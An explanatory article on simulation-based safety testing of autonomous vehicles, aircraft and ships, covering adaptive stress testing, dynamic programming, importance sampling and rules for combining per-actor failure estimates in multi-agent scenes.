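# Searching for multi-agent failures one actor at a time: factored disturbance search in simulation

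## Searching a simulation for failures when many actors can be disturbed

Before anyone relies on an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, engineers can use simulation-based safety testing to find out how it can fail. They run the system in a simulated world, use a search program to disturb that world, and watch for crashes and other breaches of the safety requirements. Much of the difficulty comes from the other cars, aircraft or ships in the scene. Each can behave in several ways at every moment, so the number of combinations multiplies with each one added. Factored search methods handle this growth by splitting the problem into a separate part for each of these other agents and then combining the parts.

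### The pieces of a test

The *system under test* is the autonomous system whose failures the engineers want to find; driving studies call it the ego vehicle. An *actor* is any other agent in the simulation whose behaviour the search may alter. A *disturbance* is a random change to that behaviour, such as a driver braking suddenly, or switching on a turn signal and then driving straight on. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more broadly, for any random influence on the environment, including wind. A *joint disturbance* is a set of disturbances, one for each actor, at the same time step.

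The simulator advances in small steps, and its state s records the system under test and everything around it. The *nominal disturbance model*, p(x | s), gives the probability of disturbance x in state s during ordinary operation. Engineers build it from expert judgement or fit it to data. The *failure set* E contains every state that counts as a failure, such as a collision. A run stops when it enters E or when it finishes without failure, for example by completing a turn or reaching a time limit.

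*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a small example in which a simulated car turns left onto a two-lane road while other cars approach. At each 0.18-second time step, each approaching car receives one of seven disturbances, including "no disturbance".

| Disturbance to one car | Probability per step | Natural logarithm |
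|---|---|---|
| None | 0.976 | −0.02 |
| Medium slowdown (1.5 m/s²) | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Major slowdown (3 m/s²) | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Medium speed-up (1.5 m/s²) | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Major speed-up (3 m/s²) | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Turn signal switches on or off | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Driver's hidden intention to turn changes | 0.001 | −6.91 |

The three researchers had no road data to fit, so they assumed that larger disturbances were less likely. Any statement about which failure is "likely" depends on assumed probabilities like these.

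### Three tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, cover methods that treat the system under test as a black box: the tester can feed it inputs and observe its behaviour but does not reason about its internals. Formal verification, which works from a mathematical model of the system, can prove that no failure exists, but it often cannot cope with large systems. Black-box methods give up the proof and look for failures instead. Writing **x** for the whole sequence of disturbances in a run and p(**x**) for its probability under the nominal model, the survey distinguishes three tasks:

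- *Falsification*: find any **x** that makes the run end in E.
- *Most-likely-failure analysis*: among all such sequences, find the one with the highest p(**x**).
- *Failure probability estimation*: compute the probability that a run ends in E when the nominal model generates the disturbances.

Falsification alone can be too easy. An oncoming car can always swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment, as Lee and colleagues point out, and no driving policy could avoid the crash. A search that accepts any failure may return many such crashes, from which an engineer learns little. Searching for the most likely failure favours events that the system might actually meet.

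Estimating a probability requires many failures, in the right proportions. Running the simulator under the nominal model and counting failures takes many runs, because failures of a mature system are rare. In the left-turn scene with four other cars, about 0.11% of such runs ended in a collision. Importance sampling speeds this up by drawing disturbances from a *proposal distribution* q, which makes failures more common than they are under the nominal model. It then corrects for the difference by giving each failing run the weight p(**x**)/q(**x**).

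After such tests, a system is usually called safe either because its estimated failure probability is below an accepted threshold or because an adequate search has found no failure. The second reason depends on the quality of the search. A Stanford AI Lab summary of this research lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. This question is more pressing for factored searches, which all take a shortcut through the space of joint disturbances.

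MIT Press was due to publish a textbook that covers these tasks, *Algorithms for Validation* by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, in November 2026. Penguin Random House's description groups falsification and failure probability estimation as sampling-based failure analysis, and lists them before formal methods for working out which states a system can reach.

### Adaptive stress testing

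The best-known method for finding the most likely failure uses a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *value function* gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state under a given policy. A related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected sum after taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. If Q is known exactly, always taking the action with the highest Q is optimal. Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate such functions, or improve a policy directly, by trial and error.

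*Adaptive stress testing* puts failure search into this form. The roles take a moment to get used to, because the learner is the adversary and not the autonomous system. Its actions are the disturbances, and the system under test belongs to the environment that the learner acts upon. For a run that ends at step N, the objective of Lee and colleagues is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_N₋₁ | s_N₋₁), subject to s_N ∈ E.

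A learner needs a reward at each step, so they turn the objective into one with three cases:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, if the run ends without a failure, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to one;
- log p(x | s), at every step before the end.

The logarithm turns the product in the objective into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. Later rewards are not discounted, because discounting would penalise an improbable disturbance less just for coming late. With the probabilities in the table, one major speed-up contributes −6.91 and two medium speed-ups contribute −9.21. If either would cause the collision, the search should choose the single major one.

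The miss distance d guides the learner before it has seen any failure. Without it, every harmless run would earn the same penalty, however close it came to a collision. The user has to define d and set the bonus R_E high enough that failures outscore harmless runs. Suppose that a collision within 19 steps needs three disturbances, each with probability 0.001. The log-likelihood terms then add up to about −21. A run of the same length with no disturbances scores about −0.5 before the miss penalty, so with a bonus of zero and a miss distance of 5, the harmless run scores higher, at −5.5 against −21. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large gap between R_E and −d. This matters more with several actors, because a *coordinated failure*, one that needs disturbances of at least two actors, tends to have more of these large negative terms.

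Once the learner has found a failure, it works only on making the path more probable. The reward does not distinguish a scrape from a head-on crash. The method also does not necessarily explore the range of ways a system can fail, a limitation that Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer set out to address.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in encounters involving two or three aircraft. The software was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly, and it returned to an earlier point in a run by replaying the same seeds. This works well for testing somebody else's software, but it complicates factoring because one global seed fixes the behaviour of every aircraft at once. To search the aircraft separately, an engineer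 would need a separate seed, or some other control, for each.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* by using it on a simulated ship. The ship's collision-avoidance system ranks the surrounding ships by collision risk and reacts only to the most threatening one, which is a known weakness. A single learned policy steered two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints. The team trained this policy on 100 traffic situations, five times with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms. On average, the resulting policies caused a collision in 66.8%, 65.2% and 51.8% of the situations. The first algorithm is a version of the second with a memory of past observations. Its lead is small compared with the variation between runs, and the version without memory had the highest single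 score.

In another experiment in the same study, the team changed the collision-avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, and the collision rate of one trained policy fell from 68% to 19%. Retraining the policy on a mixture of both versions raised the rate to 55%. So a low failure rate from a policy trained against an older version is weak evidence that the new version is safe, because the policy may be targeting the old version's weakness when the new version has a different one.

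Sitorus and colleagues also changed the original reward, replacing log p(x | s) with a penalty for abrupt changes of course and a bonus for heading towards an interception. Their collisions may well look plausible to a sailor, but they are not the most likely ones under a model of real traffic. Training runs took between 5.4 and 7.1 days on average, depending on the algorithm, on 64 processor cores, even though there were only two actors to steer. A detailed simulator presumably accounts for part of that time.

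### How fast the search grows

In the left-turn scene, each car has seven possible disturbances at each step. Two cars therefore have 49 joint disturbances, four have 7⁴ = 2,401, and ten would have about 282 million.

The number of possible disturbance sequences also grows with the length of the run. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer illustrate a sample collision that happens 19 steps, or 3.42 seconds, into the run. Over that period, a single car has 7¹⁹ possible disturbance sequences, or about 10¹⁶, and four cars have about 10⁶⁴. Both numbers are too large to enumerate, but a method that exploits the Markov assumption does not need to, because it can work from the current state without tracking how the run reached it. However, the number of states grows with the number of vehicles. The study described each vehicle by 900 discrete states, combining position, speed, lane and turn signal. The ego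 vehicle and one other car have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can go through one by one, but all five vehicles have about 6 × 10¹⁴.

Several search methods share this problem. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) reviews adaptive searches based on Gaussian processes, reinforcement learning, clustering and boosted decision trees, and finds them largely confined to simple scenarios and inefficient in high-dimensional ones. The review may emphasize these shortcomings because the paper proposes an alternative, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion.

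The simplest remedy is to shrink the test by removing actors or allowing each one fewer disturbances, at the risk of losing the interactions that would have exposed a fault. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer used a milder restriction and let only one car deviate at each step, which cuts the 2,401 options to 4 × 7 = 28. Two cars can still deviate a fifth of a second apart. The researchers acknowledge that this rule limits the complexity of the failures their search can find.

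### What a search can factor

*Factored search* keeps all the actors in the scene. It splits the joint disturbance space into one part per actor and searches or represents the parts separately. Methods differ in which of three objects they split this way.

One approach is to split the state of the scene. For example, a five-car scene can be divided into four reduced simulations, or *subproblems*, each with the ego vehicle and one other car. In the left-turn study, this replaces a space of 6 × 10¹⁴ states with four spaces of 810,000 states each.

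Another is the disturbance policy, the rule or distribution used to pick what the actors do. A full probability table over the joint disturbances of four cars needs 2,400 free numbers for each state. Four separate tables, one per car, need six numbers each, or 24 in all. In their survey, Corso and colleagues mention this kind of reduction for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts a proposal distribution towards the failures it has found. But separate tables treat the cars' choices in a given state as independent, so they cannot make one car's braking more probable when another car accelerates.

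A method can also split the value function by actor. This function is often v(s), the probability that the simulation ends in failure from state s under the nominal model, and the method may estimate it for the full scene by combining one function per actor.

A method can factor one of these objects without factoring the others. The maritime policy of Sitorus and colleagues factors none of them in this sense, because one network takes in observations of both ships and outputs commands for both, even though each ship reaches its waypoints at its own times. In the left-turn study, Corso and colleagues factor the state and most of the value function, but their search still has to choose a joint disturbance in the full scene. Solving four small problems did not reduce the 2,401 options, so they needed the rule that only one car deviates at a time.

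## Solving a separate problem for each actor

The split in the left-turn study starts with the state. In the general form that Corso and colleagues give in their survey, a *decomposition operator* D cuts the state s of the full scene into M pieces,

D(s) = {s⁽¹⁾, s⁽²⁾, …, s⁽ᴹ⁾},

and each piece s⁽ⁱ⁾ has its own set of disturbances X⁽ⁱ⁾, smaller than the full set X. Each piece then becomes a subproblem with a failure search of its own. In the left-turn scene, X⁽ⁱ⁾ holds just the seven disturbances of one approaching car. The survey describes the pieces as independent components, but the ego vehicle is in all of them, and it may drive differently once the other cars are gone.

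Splitting the problem helps mostly by reducing the number of states. In the left-turn study by Corso and colleagues, each vehicle has 900 possible states, which combine 15 positions along the lane, 15 speeds, two turn-signal settings and two lanes. At eight bytes per entry, a table with one number for each joint state takes up 6.5 megabytes for a pair of vehicles (900² = 810,000 states) and 4.7 petabytes for all five (900⁵, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ states). The four pairwise tables of the split scene take up 26 megabytes in total.

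### What each subproblem computes

Adaptive stress testing of one pair would aim for a single most likely collision. The left-turn study has a more ambitious target, the *distribution over failures*. This is the probability of each disturbance sequence **x**, given that the run ends in a failure:

f(**x**) = p(**x**) / P(failure) if the run ends in E, and 0 otherwise.

Samples from f would include every kind of failure, each as often as it occurs among failures in ordinary operation. But f is a distribution over whole sequences, and there are too many sequences to list. Two assumptions make it possible to work one step at a time. The first is that the system and its environment are Markov, with no memory beyond the current state. The second is that the dynamics are deterministic, so the current state s and the disturbance x determine the next state s′, and all the randomness comes from the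 disturbances.

Under these assumptions, the only thing left to compute is v(s), the probability of failure from each state, or *failure probability function*. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

- v(s) = 1 if s is in E;
- v(s) = 0 if the run ends in s without a failure;
- v(s) = Σₓ p(x | s) v(s′) in every other state.

The search then draws its disturbances from the policy

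π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s).

This policy multiplies the ordinary probability of each disturbance by the probability of failure from the resulting state. Dividing by v(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that in one state "no disturbance" leads to a failure probability of 0.001, a major speed-up leads to one of 0.5, and the other five disturbances lead to one of zero. With the study's disturbance probabilities, v(s) = 0.976 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.001476. The policy therefore picks the major speed-up 34% of the time, although it occurs once in a thousand steps in ordinary driving. It picks "no disturbance" the other 66% of the time, because a collision can still develop later.

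The proof that these runs follow f takes one line of algebra. The probability that π generates a particular run of N steps is the product of its choices:

[p(x₀ | s₀) v(s₁)/v(s₀)] × [p(x₁ | s₁) v(s₂)/v(s₁)] × … × [p(x_N₋₁ | s_N₋₁) v(s_N)/v(s_N₋₁)].

The product telescopes, with each v in a numerator cancelling the same v in the next denominator, which leaves p(**x**) × v(s_N)/v(s₀). If the run ends in a failure, v(s_N) = 1 and the result is p(**x**)/v(s₀). This equals f(**x**), because v(s₀) is the probability of failure from the starting state. If the run ends safely, v(s_N) = 0, so π never generates it.

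The rule was known before it was applied to cars. Ridder (2010), in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*, gives it as the known zero-variance rule for Markov chains, and *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) identifies this kind of reweighting as Doob's h-transform. "Zero variance" means that, in importance sampling, every run from s₀ has the same weight p(**x**)/π(**x**) = v(s₀), so a single run would give the exact failure probability. But applying the rule exactly requires already knowing v(s₀).

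An approximate v is still useful, because the importance weights correct for its errors. Ridder's example is a queue in which customers arrive at 0.8 times the service rate, and a failure means the queue reaches length n before it empties. For n = 250, the formula gives a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵. After ten rounds of fitting the sampling rule, Ridder estimated such probabilities from 1,000 runs, and the relative error appeared to stay bounded as n grew. But the weights cannot correct an estimate of zero in a state where the true v is positive, because the policy then never chooses a disturbance that leads there, and the search misses every failure path through that state.

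### Where the two assumptions strain

Whether the Markov assumption holds depends partly on what the engineer includes in the state. If something from the past affects the future, the engineer can add it to the state, but this makes the table larger. In the left-turn scene, one disturbance changes a driver's hidden intention to turn, so the state has to record that intention. The study's four variables do not include it by name, but the lane variable presumably captures it. For a driving program with a long internal memory, adding all the relevant history could easily make the table too large to be practical.

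Deterministic dynamics are a more restrictive assumption. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a small grid on which an adversary tries to collide with the system under test. The adversary always moves as the search directs, but the system makes its intended move only 70% of the time and otherwise moves to a random feasible square. The search can therefore weight a disturbance only by the average of v over the possible next squares. That average does not cancel with the v of the square where the system lands, so the product no longer telescopes and the weights become unequal.

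Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that this kind of testing commonly assumes deterministic transitions, but that the assumption may not hold in general. They also cite Corso's earlier result that the estimate's variance rises as the disturbances have less influence over what happens next. If the simulator exposes its other random events, an engineer can restore the assumption by letting the search choose those too. When the scene is split by actor, however, it is unclear which actor's problem should include a slip by the ego vehicle, since the slip belongs to no actor in particular.

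### Working backward from the collision

To compute v for a pair of vehicles, Corso and colleagues use *dynamic programming*, which solves the Bellman equation by repeated passes over a table of states. Suppose the table starts with 1 in every collision state and 0 everywhere else. The first pass gives a positive value to each state that is one disturbance away from a collision. The second pass reaches states two steps away, and after k passes the table covers every collision that can happen within k steps. The simulator only runs forward, one step from each state under each disturbance, while the updates carry values back from collisions to earlier states.

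Dynamic programming starts with the failures already identified, so unlike adaptive stress testing, it doesn't need a miss distance to guide it towards the first one. It also finds rare failures as readily as common ones. A chain of three one-in-a-thousand disturbances is recorded after three passes, like any other three-step chain.

The method requires a simulator that the engineer can set to any state and that outputs the next state. Corso, Kim and colleagues point out that some simulators only run whole episodes from a fixed start. The ACAS X software that Lee and colleagues tested has hidden internal state, so it could not have met this requirement.

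The grid also introduces errors. The simulated drivers aim for 29 m/s, so if the 15 speed values are evenly spaced up to that figure, they are about 2 m/s apart. A major speed-up, 3 m/s² for 0.18 seconds, changes a car's speed by only 0.54 m/s, and rounding to the nearest grid point could erase that change. The study therefore uses a *local approximation* version of dynamic programming, which estimates v between grid points from nearby entries. The resulting v is approximate even for two cars.

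### The two-vehicle experiment

Corso and colleagues tested the method on a single pair before the five-vehicle scene. They built the simulation with AutomotiveSimulator.jl, an open-source package for the Julia programming language. Every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, follows a modified version of the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets acceleration to hold a desired speed while keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The model uses a minimum gap of 5 m, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and comfortable braking at 2 m/s². A disturbance to a car's speed adds to the acceleration given by the formula.

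The modification is a set of rules for the T-junction. Cars on the through road have priority over cars turning onto it, and a right turn has priority over a left turn. A vehicle without priority uses turn signals to infer where the others are going, and their current speeds to infer when they will enter and leave the junction. If the times conflict, it brakes.

In the study's sample failure, the approaching car speeds up early in the run. The ego vehicle, which has not allowed for a change of speed, pulls out, and the two collide after 1.8 seconds, or ten steps. The mistake is understandable and could plausibly happen on a real road.

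The researchers compared four ways of choosing disturbances over a range of starting conditions: Monte Carlo, which uses the nominal probabilities; uniform importance sampling, which gives all seven disturbances equal probability; the cross-entropy method; and dynamic programming. Each failure rate comes from 1,000 runs, and each log-likelihood comes from 100 failures.

| Method | Failure rate | Log-likelihood of failures |
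|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.008 ± 0.003 | −0.311 ± 0.029 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 0.050 ± 0.007 | −5.291 ± 0.065 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 ± 0.003 | −0.452 ± 0.038 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.167 ± 0.012 | −0.656 ± 0.021 |

The log-likelihoods are apparently averages per time step, because choosing among the seven disturbances with equal probability gives an average of −5.27 per step. Over a ten-step run, they would total about −3 for Monte Carlo, −7 for dynamic programming and −53 for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling finds six times as many collisions as Monte Carlo, but it disturbs the other car in six out of seven steps, which no real driver would do. Dynamic programming finds 21 times as many as Monte Carlo, and its collisions are still fairly likely.

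The cross-entropy method barely differs from Monte Carlo. The study's version seems to have fitted one distribution for all states, which can make speed-ups more common but cannot restrict them to the moment when the ego vehicle is about to pull out. The method's criterion is probably not the cause, since Ridder proved that the method reaches the zero-variance rule when it can set a separate probability for every transition between states.

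Dynamic programming did well against these baselines but fell far short of its theoretical performance. With an exact v, every run from a state where a collision is possible would end in one, but only 16.7% of runs did. Some starting conditions may have allowed no collision, and the interpolated v is presumably responsible for much of the remaining shortfall. The log-likelihoods are consistent with this explanation. Failures found by Monte Carlo follow f by definition, so an exact π should match their log-likelihood of −0.311, but π scored −0.656. A different mix of starting conditions could also explain part of this gap, because Monte Carlo finds most of its failures from dangerous starts, whereas π can produce a collision from any start that permits one.

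The comparison also omits the computation needed to build the table. One pass over the table covers 810,000 × 7 = 5.67 million single steps. At 20 steps per run, that is equivalent to about 280,000 Monte Carlo runs, which would contain more than 2,000 collisions at a rate of 0.008. For a failure this common, building the table takes more computation than it saves. The table becomes more worthwhile as failures become rarer, because the number of states stays the same while Monte Carlo needs more runs. Corso, Kim and colleagues calculate that at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, Monte Carlo needs 10¹¹ runs to bring the relative error below 10%.

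### Why not factor the simulator's own rules?

Research on planning offers another way to break up a large decision problem, with a firmer mathematical basis. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011) describe a state by a list of variables and write the transition probability as a product of small terms. Each term gives the probability of one variable's next value and depends on only a few variables. In their running example, a ring of computers, a machine's next status depends on its own status and that of one neighbour. A working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if the neighbour has failed. The algorithms combine these terms in closed form without enumerating the states, and handled problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states.

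In their survey, Corso and colleagues rule out methods of this kind for black-box testing. The closed-form calculations use the small terms themselves, but a black-box simulator returns only the next state. A tester who tries many inputs might suspect that the ego vehicle ignores a certain car. Its behavior could still depend on that car in a few unusual states, which are the states a safety test has to cover.

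Seeing inside the black box would not necessarily help, because the junction rules in the left-turn study check every vehicle in the scene for a conflict, so the ego vehicle's next speed can depend on all four of the others. Splitting by actor works without the missing description, because the engineer removes cars from the scene and runs the real driving program on what is left. However, the left-turn study offers no guarantee for its separately solved pairs comparable to the bound that Guestrin and colleagues can compute on the quality of their approximate solution.

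### Beyond small tables

Removing actors does not always make a problem small enough for a table. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) regard dynamic programming as limited to small, discrete state spaces. One of their test cases, the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16 fighter, has 13 state variables and no other aircraft to remove. At 15 values per variable, a table would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, more than the five-car scene.

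Their method replaces the table with a neural network trained to give a distribution over disturbances for each state. It accepts continuous states and random transitions. They tested it on four systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000, using 50,000 runs per trial, and its average error was at most 6% on each. A cross-entropy baseline that ignored the state had errors of 18% to 63%. On an inverted pendulum, which can fall to either side, the baseline sampled only one side and underestimated the failure probability by 54%. The tests show how an engineer might solve a harder subproblem, but not how to combine several, because none of them has more than one other actor.

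Corso's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), extends this work to more test problems. Besides the T-junction with several vehicles, it uses two grid worlds, one of which has multiple adversaries to test multi-agent validation, and a crosswalk with one pedestrian. Corso reports that solving the subproblems independently and combining the results performed better than learning the whole task from scratch.

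## Combining the separate solutions

Dynamic programming gives the left-turn scene four pairwise tables, but to choose disturbances in the full scene, the search needs a single failure probability for all five vehicles together. A *fusion rule* F provides an estimate:

ṽ(s) = F(v₁(s⁽¹⁾), …, v_M(s⁽ᴹ⁾)),

where vᵢ is the failure probability function of subproblem i. In their survey, Corso and colleagues suggest simple arithmetic for F, such as the mean, the maximum or the minimum. Rules like these come from research on planning, in which the software controls the vehicle that is trying to avoid a collision. Planning researchers also found several of their weaknesses, though not all of these carry over to failure search.

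### Utility fusion in planning

Rosenblatt (2000), in *Optimal selection of uncertain actions by maximizing expected utility*, introduced *utility fusion* for robots. Several modules each report the utility of possible states, meaning how desirable each would be, along with their uncertainty. A central arbiter then picks the action with the highest expected utility. In sensor fusion, by contrast, a robot merges its measurements into one model of the world and plans from that, and in command fusion, modules each recommend an action and the robot reconciles the recommendations. Rosenblatt's experiments showed that utility fusion improved performance. One advantage is that utilities include the strength of a preference. If one module rates a left turn slightly above the alternatives and another calculates that it leads off a cliff, command fusion counts their recommendations equally, while utility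 fusion gives more weight to avoiding the cliff.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had each module learn its own Q-values from its own reward function. Their arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The system reaches a globally optimal policy if the modules learn with Sarsa, which updates each estimate using the action the whole system takes next. It does not if they learn with Q-learning, which updates each estimate as if the next action were the one with the highest Q-value for that module alone. They illustrated these results in two domains that require several behaviours to work together.

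*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) cites this work for the point that separately learned utilities become "selfish". Each utility is the reward that a module could expect if it controlled the whole system from the next step onwards. The modules cannot all have control, so the sum of their utilities includes rewards that the system will never collect together.

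Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that an agent can go to goal A, go to goal B or wait. Each goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and each step of delay multiplies a future reward by 0.9. The module for A values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes that the agent will go to A on the next step. The module for B also values waiting at 0.9, for the corresponding reason. Waiting therefore scores 1.8 in total, while going to either goal scores 1. The agent waits forever and earns nothing. In general, the sum of the modules' separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of their sum:

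Σⱼ maxₐ Qⱼ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a).

One remedy is to have every module evaluate the arbitrator's actual choices. Laroche and colleagues prove that this amounts to ordinary Q-learning on the whole problem if each module observes the full state, but learning may fail to converge if each observes only its own part. Even so, in a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, modules with partial observations scored about as well as the selfish ones and coped much better with noise. Another remedy is to have all the modules evaluate the same fixed policy, such as acting at random. Their values then add up consistently, but they are a poor guide for long-term planning because the system will not act at random.

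### More than one aircraft to avoid

Researchers on aircraft collision avoidance adopted these ideas because a joint solution would have taken too much computing time and memory. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) computes a table of expected costs for an encounter with one other aircraft, called an intruder. Each additional intruder would add at least two variables, its relative altitude and its vertical rate, and would multiply the computing time and memory by at least 100. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that a single-intruder table took about ten minutes to compute and filled about 300 megabytes. At that rate, a table for two intruders would take at least 17 hours to compute and fill at least 30 gigabytes.

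The simplest way to reuse the single-intruder table is to follow its advice for the nearest intruder. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos show how this fails when an aircraft flies between two others that are 400 feet apart in altitude. If the upper one is slightly closer, the advice is to descend, which takes the aircraft towards the lower one. The system would later reverse the advice, but climbing or waiting would have been better from the start. In *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011), Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer evaluated several ways to build on the single-intruder solution.

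Asmar (2013), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, compares two fusion rules for the same family of systems. Both combine the costs of each action across intruders and choose the action with the lowest result. One adds the costs and the other takes their maximum. Asmar's invented example shows how they can disagree:

| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
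| Cost for intruder 2 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 11 | 8 |

The sum favours climbing, which avoids intruder 2 but may lead to a conflict with intruder 1, while the maximum favours descending, which is tolerable for both intruders.

The sum also overcounts the penalty for disturbing the pilot with an alert. It adds the penalty once per intruder even though the pilot hears only one alert, so the system may alert too late. Under either rule, distant, harmless intruders can also distort the result. Asmar therefore includes an intruder only if the system would alert for that intruder alone, after which the two rules give very similar advice. Asmar also proves that if no single intruder justifies an alert, neither rule will give one. This can be a drawback when an early alert would let the aircraft pass above or below the whole group.

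Asmar cites a count of 3,803 real encounters of this kind over nine months, 95% of which involved only three aircraft. *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Roux, Perotto and Picard, 2025) simulated encounters between two to eight aircraft that started around a circle 45 km across and flew towards its centre, with 50,000 runs for each combination of rule and number of aircraft. With two aircraft, none of the six rules tested led to a near-collision. With more than three, choosing by the sum caused more near-collisions than turning at random, even though the sum is the official rule for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Choosing by the maximum did better than choosing by the sum, and a version that gave more weight to nearby intruders did best with more than six aircraft.

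This test was severe because all the aircraft headed for the same area and used the same rule, mostly without coordinating. The sum may have done poorly partly because it repeats penalties, so it penalises each sharp turn more heavily when there are more intruders. That would favour flying straight on towards the crowded centre.

### From avoiding failures to causing them

Suppose that a planner's only reward is −1 for a collision. Its utility for an action with respect to entity i is then Qᵢ = −Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the probability of colliding with that entity. The entity with the lowest utility is the one with the highest collision probability:

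minᵢ Qᵢ = −maxᵢ Pᵢ.

A cautious planner chooses the action that maximizes minᵢ Qᵢ, which minimizes the largest collision probability. Bouton and colleagues call this rule max-min. A failure search also uses the largest probability but favours disturbances that increase it, so the planner's minimum over utilities becomes a maximum over failure probabilities. Asmar's rule already takes a maximum because it uses costs rather than utilities.

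Taking the minimum of the failure probabilities would be a strange choice for the left-turn scene, although the survey mentions it as an option. Once one car has passed the junction and can no longer hit the ego vehicle, its failure probability is zero, so the minimum is also zero, however dangerous the other cars are.

Causing a failure is also easier to split into separate problems than avoiding one. An aircraft must avoid every intruder with one set of controls, so the advice for different intruders can conflict. In a failure search, each actor has its own controls, and the search needs to find only one collision.

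Whether the estimates are selfish depends on how the engineer solves the subproblems. The function vᵢ uses the nominal disturbance model, in which nobody deliberately steers actor i towards a collision, so it resembles the remedy in which all the modules evaluate one fixed policy. Adaptive stress testing of each pair would make the estimates selfish again, because each Q-function would be based on the assumption that the search will use that pair's actor to cause the failure from then on. Neither method accounts for how the ego vehicle would react to the cars left out of the pair.

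### Four rules on the same numbers

Take a scene with two actors and failure probabilities v₁ = 0.02 and v₂ = 0.05.

| Rule | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (v₁ + v₂)/2 | 0.035 |
| Maximum | max(v₁, v₂) | 0.05 |
| Sum | v₁ + v₂ | 0.07 |
| Product rule | 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) | 0.069 |

The product rule is the standard formula for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Here, the probability that neither happens is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. The sum is higher by v₁v₂ = 0.001 because it double-counts the case in which both happen.

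Even without independence, the probability that at least one of two events happens is at least the larger of their probabilities and at most their sum. If the two values are right for the full scene, the true failure probability is between 0.05 and 0.07, so the mean is too low. The rules differ more as actors are added. For four actors at 0.05 each, the mean and the maximum are still 0.05, while the sum is 0.20 and the product rule gives 0.185. The sum can also exceed one. For two actors at 0.6 each, it is 1.2, while the product rule gives 0.84.

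The search follows the earlier policy π with the fused estimate ṽ in place of v. It divides by the total over all options instead of by ṽ(s), because a fused estimate generally does not satisfy the Bellman equation. Suppose that a sudden speed-up by car 1 would double v₁ to 0.04, that one by car 2 would double v₂ to 0.10, and that both values would stay about the same without a disturbance. The table shows how much each rule raises the odds of choosing an option over no disturbance, compared with the nominal odds.

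| Next disturbance | v₁ and v₂ afterwards | Mean | Sum | Product rule | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 and 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car 1 speeds up | 0.04 and 0.05 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Car 2 speeds up | 0.02 and 0.10 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 2 |
| Both speed up | 0.04 and 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 1.97 | 2 |

The mean and the sum have the same effect on the search here, because they differ by a constant factor that cancels in the division. The factor matters when one option is an immediate collision, because the simulator gives that option a known value of 1, while the mean gives every option that might lead to a later collision half the value that the sum would. A search using the mean would therefore favor immediate collisions too strongly.

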